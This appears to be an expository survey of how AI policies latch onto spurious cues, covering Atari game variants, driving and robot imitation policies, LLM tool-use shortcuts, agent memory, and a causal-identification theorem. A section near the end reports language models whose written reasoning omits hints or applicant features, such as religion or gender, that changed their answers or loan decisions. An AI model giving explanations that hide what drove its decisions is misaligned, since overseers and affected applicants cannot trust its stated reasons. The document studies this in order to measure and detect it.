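Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, did not expose the problem. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles. Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues write in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that this leads viewers to think the agent has understood that it should return the ball past the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved down and missed. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but could not show that the agent was using that paddle to locate the ball.

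The same coincidence affected a program that Dillies and colleagues wrote to infer the game's rules from recordings. It produced the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's speed, because this simple rule fits nearly every frame. They suggest changing the ball's speed to see whether the paddle's movement depends on it.

### Easier games, lower scores

Pong was one of many such cases. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded the suite to more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most of the changes are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder, so that a lower score can't be explained by added difficulty.

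The researchers tested agents from six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. For comparison, 160 people each learned one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played a variation for another 15. The analysis included 128 of these people. The table shows some of the scores on the original games and their variations. DQN and IMPALA are two more of the six algorithms. The agents' scores are averages over the middle half of their results.

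| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

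Games use different scales, so Blüml and colleagues also calculate a relative change. With M for the agent's score and R for the score of a policy that acts at random, it is

[(M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

A value of −100% means the agent has lost its entire advantage over random play. A random policy scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's change in that game is about −85% and IMPALA's about −10%. IMPALA was the least affected of the agents that learn from raw images, but even it lost more than half its advantage in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

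The human scores show that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people. The participants were beginners, though, and the comparison doesn't show that they played better than the agents. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, they averaged −12 and the PPO agents averaged −15. The participants had also practised the original game before they saw the modified one, which may account for some of their smaller gains.

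Giving an agent objects instead of raw pixels helped in some games. PPO agents that saw only masks marking the objects on the screen fell from 18 to 12 against the lazy opponent, while ordinary PPO agents fell to −15. Decision-tree agents had the smallest overall drop of any type, 20%. The masks and trees still contain the opponent's position, so they don't remove the coincidence.

The drops don't all have the same cause. In Kangaroo, the player can score by punching monkeys but is supposed to rescue her child at the top of the screen. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize fighting enemies over the rescue, so removing the monkeys removes their main source of points. But when Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on Kangaroo without enemies, they also scored 0. These agents probably never reached the child by chance and so had nothing to learn from. This suggests that the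 zero score is due more to the difficulty of discovering the rescue than to a misleading cue.

The results for Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, are also hard to interpret. A policy that waits for the car ahead to pass would wait forever if the cars stopped, which could explain why DQN and PPO scored low with stopped cars. But in another version, labelled "stop all cars edge", PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11, so the result probably depends on where the cars stop. Some changes helped the agents. In StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

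### Brake lights and a car's own speed

Many driving policies learn by imitating recorded human drivers. Such a policy can learn to respond to something that accompanied the driver's action without causing it, an error known as causal confusion. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, whose example is a brake light that the policy can see. The light comes on because the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the recordings closely, but nothing prompts it to start braking. Without the light, it would have had to learn from the road, so giving an imitating policy more information can make it drive worse.

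A car's own speed and acceleration can mislead a policy in the same way, because they also result from the driver's earlier decisions. Developers often score driving policies in open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with the path the human driver took but never let the policy steer. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that policies can perform competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation information, without seeing the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that feed the car's motion straight into the planner, and adds a branch that plans from the surroundings alone.

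In closed-loop tests, the policy drives a simulated car and has to deal with the consequences. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the poor closed-loop results of imitation-trained policies to causal confusion. Its method takes more of the training signal from the perceived scene and less from the recorded path. It reached a 48.64% success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, well above earlier methods.

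Other tests ask whether a policy responds to the right road users. In the CausalAgents benchmark, human labellers mark the road users whose presence influences the driver, and the test deletes road users they left unmarked. A sound policy should hardly change its output. Guo and colleagues replace the labellers with physics. They take a trained planner, remove its internal representation of one detected object at a time and measure how far the planned path moves. They then compare this influence, I, with a score ρ for how plausibly the object could affect the car. The score depends mainly on whether the object is in the car's way, how soon the two could collide and what kind of object it is. The method flags objects with a high value of

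I × (1 − ρ),

which it adjusts upwards if the influence varies a lot between conditions such as weather or road type.

They applied this to the planner SparseDrive, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

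Guo and colleagues also describe a flaw in tests that delete every object with a low ρ and check that the plan stays the same. A repair that has already removed all those objects will get a perfect score, whether or not ρ was right. They therefore also built scenes in which they fixed each object's status in advance. On those scenes, their method scored 0.92 on a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and the next-best method scored 0.50.

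The physics score also has a weakness, because an object that can't hit the car may still carry useful information. A driver who sees a bus at a stop across the road, for example, could infer that passengers are about to cross. The method might flag a planner for slowing down in response to the bus, even though that would be sensible.

### A white background and a stack of books

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, studied a spurious feature in a physical robot. The robot arm has to take a book from a shelf. If the book is on its own, the arm can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, it has to use a vertical pull so that the top book doesn't fall. The policy learned by imitation from 120 demonstrations:

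- 60 with the book on its own and a white background
- 20 with a book on top and a white background
- 40 with a book on top and a dark background

The two motions are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background use the horizontal pull. The robot succeeded in 44% of 25 trials with a white background. It often pulled horizontally even with the book on top, and the book fell.

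Agia and colleagues traced the failures to particular demonstrations. For each demonstration, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would change the probability of the actions the robot took in its trials. They then added up the effects from successful trials and subtracted those from failed ones. A demonstration with a low total had mostly encouraged actions that led to failure. They discarded the lowest-ranked half, which left a more balanced set, and a policy trained on that set succeeded in 84% of trials.

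A simpler method, which trained a classifier to tell successful trials from failed ones, made the problem harder to see. The classifier appeared to attribute the failures to the book on top, because the failures had that in common. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would remove examples of the vertical pull and strengthen the link between the white background and the horizontal pull.

The background stayed white in every trial, so the trials did not directly test its effect. The evidence that it determined the motion is the pattern of failures and the improvement after retraining. But removing horizontal demonstrations could have made the vertical pull more likely against any background. Repeating the trials with the original policy, the same stacked books and a dark background would show whether the background determined the motion.

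In another task, the robot had to move a box under a shelf. It had seen 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of lifting it into position first, and it always slid the box. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The change was not visible in the camera image, and the robot failed every trial. Policies trained on the selected demonstrations used the lifting method more and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. The original policy depended on a physical condition it could not detect, that the box would slide, rather than on a spurious feature.

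### Robots that ignore instructions

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks where many of these models now succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven aspects of these tasks: object layout, camera angle, the robot's starting position, the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. *See What Matters* (2026) counts 10,030 test tasks in LIBERO-Plus. Modest changes, particularly to the camera angle and starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%.

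Rewording the instruction made little difference, which could mean that the models understood the new wording or that they never used the instruction. Further experiments in *LIBERO-Plus* pointed to the second explanation. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also found that models produced the same movements when the instruction was corrupted or replaced with meaningless text. They still carried out the grasping motion after the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one. Success fell from over 90% to 0.0%. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes these results to the models having memorised sequences of movements and the layouts they belonged to.

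Newer models do better on some of these tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded on 96.75% of the original LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, without any training on the changes. It succeeded on 83.86% of the tasks with altered instructions, but this figure alone doesn't show that it was following them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a training method meant to reduce reliance on visual shortcuts. The resulting model succeeded on 68% to 70% of tasks with a changed camera angle, lighting, background or noise level, but remained weak when the instruction or the robot's starting position changed.

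Policies with the same success rate on standard tasks can also have different weaknesses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change in 93,800 rollouts. Two policies both had a success rate of 95.00% on the unchanged tasks, but their overall rates under the changes differed by 7.71 percentage points. Distracting instructions nearly eliminated success for two of the seven policies, while motion blur was especially damaging to another. A policy that ignores its instructions would not fail because of distracting ones, so these two evidently do respond to language, though not always to the relevant part.

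### Is the policy misled or just unfamiliar with the change?

A network may do badly on any input that differs from its training data, even if it relied on the right variables. This is a serious objection to tests that report only a score. Blüml and colleagues treat a drop in an easier game as evidence of a shortcut, but an easier game can still look unfamiliar. In Breakout, for example, turning the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. The PPO agents receive greyscale images, so the red may have made the ball harder for the network to detect, though people could still see it easily.

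PPO still scored 413 when Breakout's blocks were turned red instead, so an unfamiliar colour isn't enough to ruin its play. That narrows the problem to the paddle and ball, but it doesn't show whether the policy depends on their exact shade or can no longer detect them.

Training a new agent on the modified game, as Delfosse and colleagues did, shows whether the game is still learnable, but not why the original agent failed. A policy that used the right variables but had never seen the change would produce the same pair of scores.

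Better tests combine familiar parts in new ways. Agent A in the maze had seen both floors and both pill positions, and only the pairing was new. The lazy opponent in Pong nearly meets this standard because, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, changes of this kind introduce no new pixel values. But the motionless paddle is still a new pattern over time and could confuse a network that was tracking the ball.

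A policy's behavior after the change is often more informative than its score. A policy that follows a particular cue should keep acting competently, but in the direction the cue indicates, while one that simply fails should make many kinds of errors. The CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and the robots in *LIBERO-PRO* still carried out a complete grasp. The corresponding test in Pong would be to move the opponent's paddle to various heights while keeping the ball's path the same, and see whether the agent's paddle followed.

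Changing the training data can then confirm where the error came from. In CoinRun, the agent ignored the coin less often when the coin's position varied more in training, as one would expect if the fixed position had caused the error.

The camera tests in *LIBERO-Plus* have none of these features. Moving the camera changes nearly every pixel, so a policy that located the right object by sight could fail as badly as one that had memorised the scene. *RoboSeed* warns that the kinds of change it compares differ in difficulty, so a lower score for one doesn't show that the policy depends on it more.

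## What does changing one detail of the input reveal?

A simulator test changes the world and lets the policy run on. A counterfactual probe changes only the policy's input, and only at one decision. The analyst keeps the world and the history as they are, edits one feature of the input and compares the policy's next choice with the one it makes on the original input. If the policy chooses action a with probability π(a | x) on input x, and x′ is the same input with one feature changed, the result of the probe is

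π(a | x′) − π(a | x).

In the garden, an analyst can tell the calendar controller from the humidity controller by editing only the month in the controller's input, without simulating any weather. Probes only require running the policy on chosen inputs, so they also work where no simulator exists, such as for an agent that uses the live web.

Probes are much weaker at finding levers. Changing the humidity reading from wet to dry makes the sensor-wetting controller choose a burst, but the comparison doesn't include the burst's effects, so the probe can't show that the burst works by wetting the sensor. An exception is an input that itself describes the consequences of acting, as when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an ambulance was already on its way.

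### From saliency maps to edited scenes

Saliency maps were the first widely used probes for policies that take images as input. Many of them alter one part of an image at a time, for example by blurring a small patch or covering one object with the background colour, and highlight the regions where this changes the network's output most. The maps that failed to expose the shortcut in Pong are of the same kind.

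In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that cited saliency maps as evidence. The papers reported further experiments for only three of those claims. The researchers then tested three claims of their own in Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the state of the game directly. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, one agent's saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall. This fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim for such gaps. If that explanation were right, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. In the maze game Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to stand out more than distant ones, but moving an enemy closer had almost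 no effect on the saliency map.

In these two tests, the researchers examined the maps but not the agent's moves, so the results undermine the argument from the map without showing that the agent ignores gaps or enemies. In a third test, they also measured performance. The map highlighted the score displayed on Amidar's screen, which has no bearing on how to play. When the researchers kept resetting the score or replacing it with random numbers, the agent earned fewer points, typically because it died earlier, so it was using the displayed score as a cue. But the highlight on the score followed much the same pattern whichever change they made, so the map didn't show how the agent used it.

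In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) reversed the test by first picking a different action, then having a neural network generate the change to the input that would produce it. They define a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the actual state but leads the agent to choose action a′ instead of a. One part of their system compresses a game image into a code that leaves out the information that predicts the agent's action. Another part reconstructs the image from that code and a chosen set of action probabilities, so changing the probabilities should change only the details that affect the agent's choice.

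In a test of this method, 30 people with no expertise in machine learning compared two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship. After watching a video of each agent, 17 people picked out the flawed one. After studying the generated images, 27 did, and 60% could name the flaw, which nobody could do after watching only the videos.

Later measurements make this success harder to interpret. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) fed such images back to the agents and found that the method of Olson and colleagues produced the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases, compared with 46% to 70% for a newer method. An image that doesn't change the agent's action isn't a counterfactual state, even if people find it useful. People who saw the newer method's images understood the strategies of three Pac-Man agents better than people who saw none, but were no better at choosing the right agent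 for a task.

Neither technique has advanced much. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that saliency maps were still the most common way to explain an agent's actions, and that only five methods used counterfactual states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) replaces the image generator with a world model trained to predict backwards in time, which reconstructs the earlier state that would fit a different action. But according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning policies have still been applied only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

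For cars and robots, researchers now edit realistic inputs one object or one phrase at a time. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. When a model named an object as its reason, such as a stopped truck, they erased that object from the camera frames. The editing software also removed shadows and reflections, and people discarded scenes with leftover traces, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights. The models then stopped mentioning the object, so their descriptions depend on what the cameras show.

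Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same but changed a robot's instruction to name a different object within reach. In full simulated rollouts, four policies still headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The researchers also ran a probe in the strict sense, giving the policies the same image with different instructions and comparing the network's intermediate predictions of the action without carrying anything out. The predictions changed, so the instruction is a cue, but it rarely decides which object the robot picks up. A probe therefore has to check whether the output changed in the right direction, not just whether it changed.

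### A tag that triggers the wrong tool

Language-model agents often use tools such as web search or a Python interpreter. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to pick a tool because of irrelevant text in the prompt. They split the input into the question, x_c, and some added text, a. With R = 1 for a correct answer, a policy has a spurious correlation between the text and a tool T if two conditions hold:

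- π(T | x_c, a) ≫ π(T | x_c): the text makes the agent much more likely to use the tool.
- P(R = 1 | x_c, T) ≤ P(R = 1 | x_c, another choice): using the tool doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer.

The second condition includes calls that are useless but harmless. An agent can search the web, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

To measure the effect, they make two copies of every test question, one with the added text and one without, and calculate

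ΔTool = (tool-call rate with the text) − (tool-call rate without it).

This covers only the first condition. The second depends on the choice of test questions, since a web search shouldn't help with a maths problem.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematical questions from DeepMath, which suit Python. They rewarded only correct answers. In each training run, they added one piece of text to every factual question and to none of the mathematical ones. The text was a tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The table shows what the trained agents did on mathematical questions from DeepMath and GSM8K, an easier set not used in training.

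| Added text | Test set | Searches, with → without text | Accuracy, with → without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% → 0.9% | 83.0% → 84.4% |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% → 2.7% | 53.4% → 54.0% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% → 1.2% | 86.4% → 89.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% → 1.8% | 56.4% → 57.8% |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% → 0.0% | 81.6% → 93.4% |
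| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% → 1.7% | 48.8% → 57.4% |

The drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly the shortcut affects searching. The web-index tag raised unneeded searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and on DeepMath it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Someone who scored only the answers would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut. The answer-format instruction caused far fewer searches on GSM8K than the tag did, yet it lowered accuracy there by 11.8 points. Some of that drop probably comes from the instruction itself, because on DeepMath an agent trained without any added text also lost 5.2 points when the instruction was present.

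Yang and colleagues also reversed the experiment, adding code-related text to the mathematical questions in training and testing on factual questions. This had little effect. The opening line of a Python script caused the largest rise in Python calls, 5.2 points, but it also caused a rise of 4.1 points in an agent trained without it.

They attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematical questions stayed flat, so it had no reliable habit of using Python that the text could trigger. The text's meaning also mattered, since attaching code-related text to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. If competence is the main factor, agents will become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using their tools. But the evidence comes from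 one small model, two kinds of task and a single run per condition.

An imperfect coincidence in training was enough to produce the shortcut. With the answer-format instruction, the shortcut still appeared when 80% of the training examples containing the instruction were paired with search, and disappeared at 70%.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A correct answer added 1 point, and each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary subtracted 0.5. Searches on mathematical questions fell to 0.3% or less, with little or no loss of accuracy. An agent that had stopped searching on every question would produce the same figures, so the test should also include factual questions that require a search.

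### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

An agent can also pick up spurious patterns after training. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines three ways in which these records can mislead:

- **A recorded common cause.** In a simulated household, agents that visit the fridge first tend to succeed, because both things are common in tasks that involve cooling something.
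- **An unrecorded common cause.** A well-tuned policy may both explore in a spiral and succeed more often, but the memory contains nothing about how well tuned the policy was.
- **Selection.** In an online shop, a product can reach the top search results by matching the request or by being cheap. Among the top results, price and fit are then related even if they are unrelated in the full catalogue.

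To confirm that a pattern is spurious, the researchers replay recorded episodes with the suspected common cause held at one value, and compare them with episodes in which it varies. The association should disappear in the first set and reappear in the second. A statistical check on the original records must also give the same result. For example, visiting the fridge first correlates with success at 0.62 overall, but at only 0.03 after controlling for task type.

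Two of the four environments don't allow the replay that clamping requires, so in those a language model rewrites the relevant part of the episode and a second model looks for contradictions. The researchers also can't clamp a cause that wasn't recorded, so they use a measured stand-in and note the remaining uncertainty.

This shows only that the pattern is a coincidence. To test whether agents act on it, the researchers plant it in memory and ask questions that have a tempting wrong answer. On the household tasks, a memory system called AriGraph raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.6-27B from 51.9% to 86.2%, but it also raised how often the model followed patterns with an unrecorded common cause, from 7.3% to 77.4%. Much of that second increase is expected, because an agent without memory never sees the planted records. A correction that removes what records from the same step have in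 common helped only partly, cutting the corresponding rate from 57.6% to 38.3% with another memory system and model.

### Stated reasons and measured causes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text reliably named the cues behind each choice, analysts could read it instead of running most of the probes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to test this by changing part of the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions the change if and only if it altered the decision.

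*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve models. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used the same six types of hint and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are older than the current generation.

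The rates depend heavily on what one counts. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an analyst who sees only the answers will miss most acknowledgements. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated decisions with their actual ones and found that the mismatch varied tenfold with the method for extracting the stated decision from the text.

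Researchers can use hints to test only for influences they already have in mind. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for others. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The tested model may approve some applications only with the feature and others only without it. If these two numbers differ by more than chance would explain, the feature has an influence. The influence counts as unstated if the tested model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

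Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an added sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The 12.4% figure may understate how often the model mentioned religion when religion did change the decision. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns, a model's output can vary from run to run, so some of the decisions would have flipped without the added sentence. In those cases, the model was right not to mention religion.

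Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its action changes. Manalu and colleagues reversed the decision in a driving model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, because any change of wording may affect a network's output. In Alpamayo-1.5, the reversal moved the path about 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed.

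*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a stronger link between written reasoning and action in a robot policy. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, corrupting the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. Policies evidently differ in whether their written reasoning steers their actions, so analysts have to test each one.

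Even unedited reasoning may not match the action. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. This measure may understate how often Alpamayo-1.5's path matches its reasoning, which can describe moves as small as a nudge to the right past some barricades. A car that edges right on a road that bends left will still end up on the left.

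### When the edit itself misleads

An edit can produce an input the policy would never encounter. Olson and colleagues' generator once drew two submarines in Seaquest, although its training images never contained more than one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a generated frame meant to explain why Ms. Pac-Man would turn left, but she is missing from it. The policy may respond to how unusual such an image is rather than to the detail that was edited.

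An edit that separates two variables that always coincided in training inevitably makes the input somewhat unusual. To account for this, analysts can make a control edit that is about as unusual but shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase or the removal of an irrelevant object, and compare the policy's responses to the two edits.

An edit can also change several things at once, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving a game character also changes its distance from every enemy. The answer-format instruction in the tool experiment has the same problem, because it supplies a possible cue and also changes how the agent has to write its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to screen out such edits, and they often test the same feature in several ways. To vary a job applicant's gender, some edits swap pronouns and others change the first name.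 Claude Sonnet 4's unstated preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the edit.

Keeping the history fixed can make it contradict the edited images. Manalu and colleagues erased a vehicle from the camera frames but kept the record of the car's own recent motion. If the car had already been braking for that vehicle, the record still showed the braking, and a policy that relies on the car's speed would continue to slow down. Its path would hardly change, even if the vehicle had been the original reason for braking.

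Other shortcuts are hard to detect by testing a single decision. The maze agent without memory kept to one wall, so that its position recorded a floor tile it could no longer see. A probe at the end of the corridor could show that the agent's position determined its turn, but not that the tile had determined its position. Small effects can also add up over many steps. If a cue raises the chance of an unneeded action from zero to 2% at each step, the chance of at least one such action in 50 independent steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who sampled one of those decisions 30 times would have about a 55% chance of seeing no unneeded action.

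An early error may also grow or fade. *The Trap of Trajectory* followed agents after a single misleading retrieval and found that their accuracy dropped over later steps and sometimes partly recovered. The effect on the first decision doesn't show whether the error will grow or fade, so the analyst has to keep the agent running past that decision.

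## Can a causal model be reconstructed from how an agent adapts to changed environments?

An agent that does well in many changed environments has to adjust its behaviour to each, and the adjustments reveal something about how the environment works. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes, an analyst can work out the environment's causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. The analyst changes the other variables without needing to observe them.

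### The policy oracle

Richens and Everitt represent the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention σ and returns the policy the agent follows in the resulting environment:

σ ↦ π_σ(decision | observations).

The oracle is δ-optimal if the policy's regret is at most δ in every environment the analyst may ask about, and optimal if δ = 0. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its policy; it might read a description of the change, or collect new data and retrain.

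The analyst may ask about any local intervention, written do(V = f(V)), which replaces the value a variable would have had with some function of that value. Examples include setting V to a constant, moving an object three steps to the left, and swapping 0 and 1. The function can't depend on any other variable, because an analyst who doesn't yet know the graph might make V depend on one of its own effects, creating a causal loop. The analyst may also mix interventions, applying σ₁ with probability q and σ₂ otherwise, and may hide some of the agent's observations.

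Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorems make two assumptions about the task. The task must be unmediated, meaning that the decision can't affect the utility through the environment. The best policy must also depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well everywhere without knowing anything about it. The analyst also needs to know the agent's utility function and have a complete list of the relevant variables, including all common causes.

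Let G be the causal graph, and let P(v | pa) be the probability that a variable takes the value v given the values pa of its direct causes. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** The decisions of an optimal oracle determine G and every P(v | pa), for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility.
- **Theorem 2.** The decisions of a δ-optimal oracle determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ). The error bound γ is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.
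- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, anyone who has the true model can compute an optimal policy for every such intervention. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε.

Theorems 1 and 2 hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

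### Reading a probability from a switch

A small example shows how a decision can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a variable Y is 0 or 1 without observing anything first. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Another variable, X, may affect Y. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1), and suppose that p is 0.8, which the analyst doesn't know.

Asking the agent what it would guess under do(X = 1) reveals little. It guesses 1, which shows only that p is above one half. So the analyst describes a mixture: the environment is do(X = 1) with probability q, and do(Y = 0) otherwise. Now Y equals 1 with probability qp. Guessing 1 earns qp on average and guessing 0 earns 1 − qp, so an optimal agent switches from 0 to 1 when these are equal, at

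q = 1/(2p).

The analyst varies q and finds the switch at 0.625, which gives p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. The analyst then repeats the procedure with do(X = 0) and finds the switch at 0.833, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.6 in that case. Setting X changes the probability that Y equals 1, so X affects Y. The analyst could not have established this from recordings of X and Y, because they would also be correlated if Y affected X.

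If p is below one half, the agent guesses 0 under do(X = 1), and the analyst mixes in do(Y = 1) instead. In general, the analyst picks a second intervention σ′ that fixes every variable and makes a different decision best. Let Δ₀ be the advantage of that decision over the original one under σ′, and Δ₁ its advantage under σ, which is negative. The switch comes at

q = 1/(1 − Δ₁/Δ₀).

The analyst knows the utility function, so they can calculate Δ₀ and then use it with the switching point to find Δ₁. In the example, Δ₀ = 1 and Δ₁ = 1 − 2p.

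### From one arrow to the whole graph

The analyst can now work backwards from the utility to find how strongly a third variable, Z, affects X, even though the agent has only guessed Y. Suppose Z affects Y only through X, and let r be the unknown probability that X = 1 under do(Z = 1). Under that intervention, Y equals 1 with probability 0.8r + 0.6(1 − r). If the agent switches at q = 0.667, this probability is 0.75, so r = 0.75.

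Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step along every path that leads to the utility. To find the direct causes of a variable, the analyst holds all the other variables fixed and then changes them one at a time. If changing one of them shifts the variable's probabilities, it is a direct cause. For a variable with more than two values, a local intervention leaves one value alone and turns all the others into a single second value, so each switch again determines only one unknown.

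The theorems also limit what training can achieve. Passive recordings of X and Y usually fit both X → Y and Y → X. If a training method could turn such recordings into a policy with low regret under every shift, an analyst could use that policy to find the direction of the arrow, which the recordings don't determine. So no method can guarantee such a policy without further assumptions or data. Designers can therefore sometimes rule out a guarantee of full robustness from the training data alone.

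### Agents that are only nearly optimal

If the agent's regret can be as high as δ, it may switch somewhat early or late. Richens and Everitt show that the observed switch lies between q(1 − δ/Δ₀) and q(1 + δ/Δ₀), where q is the optimal switching point. In the example, with a regret of up to 0.1, the switch for do(X = 1) can fall between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the analyst's estimate of p could be between about 0.73 and 0.89.

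The analyst can still sometimes be sure that an arrow exists. If the switches come at 0.625 and 0.833 and regret is at most 0.1, then the probability of Y = 1 is between 0.72 and 0.88 under do(X = 1), and between 0.54 and 0.66 under do(X = 0). The ranges don't overlap, so X must affect Y. They would overlap if regret could exceed about 0.14. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so their graph contains no false arrows but may miss weak ones.

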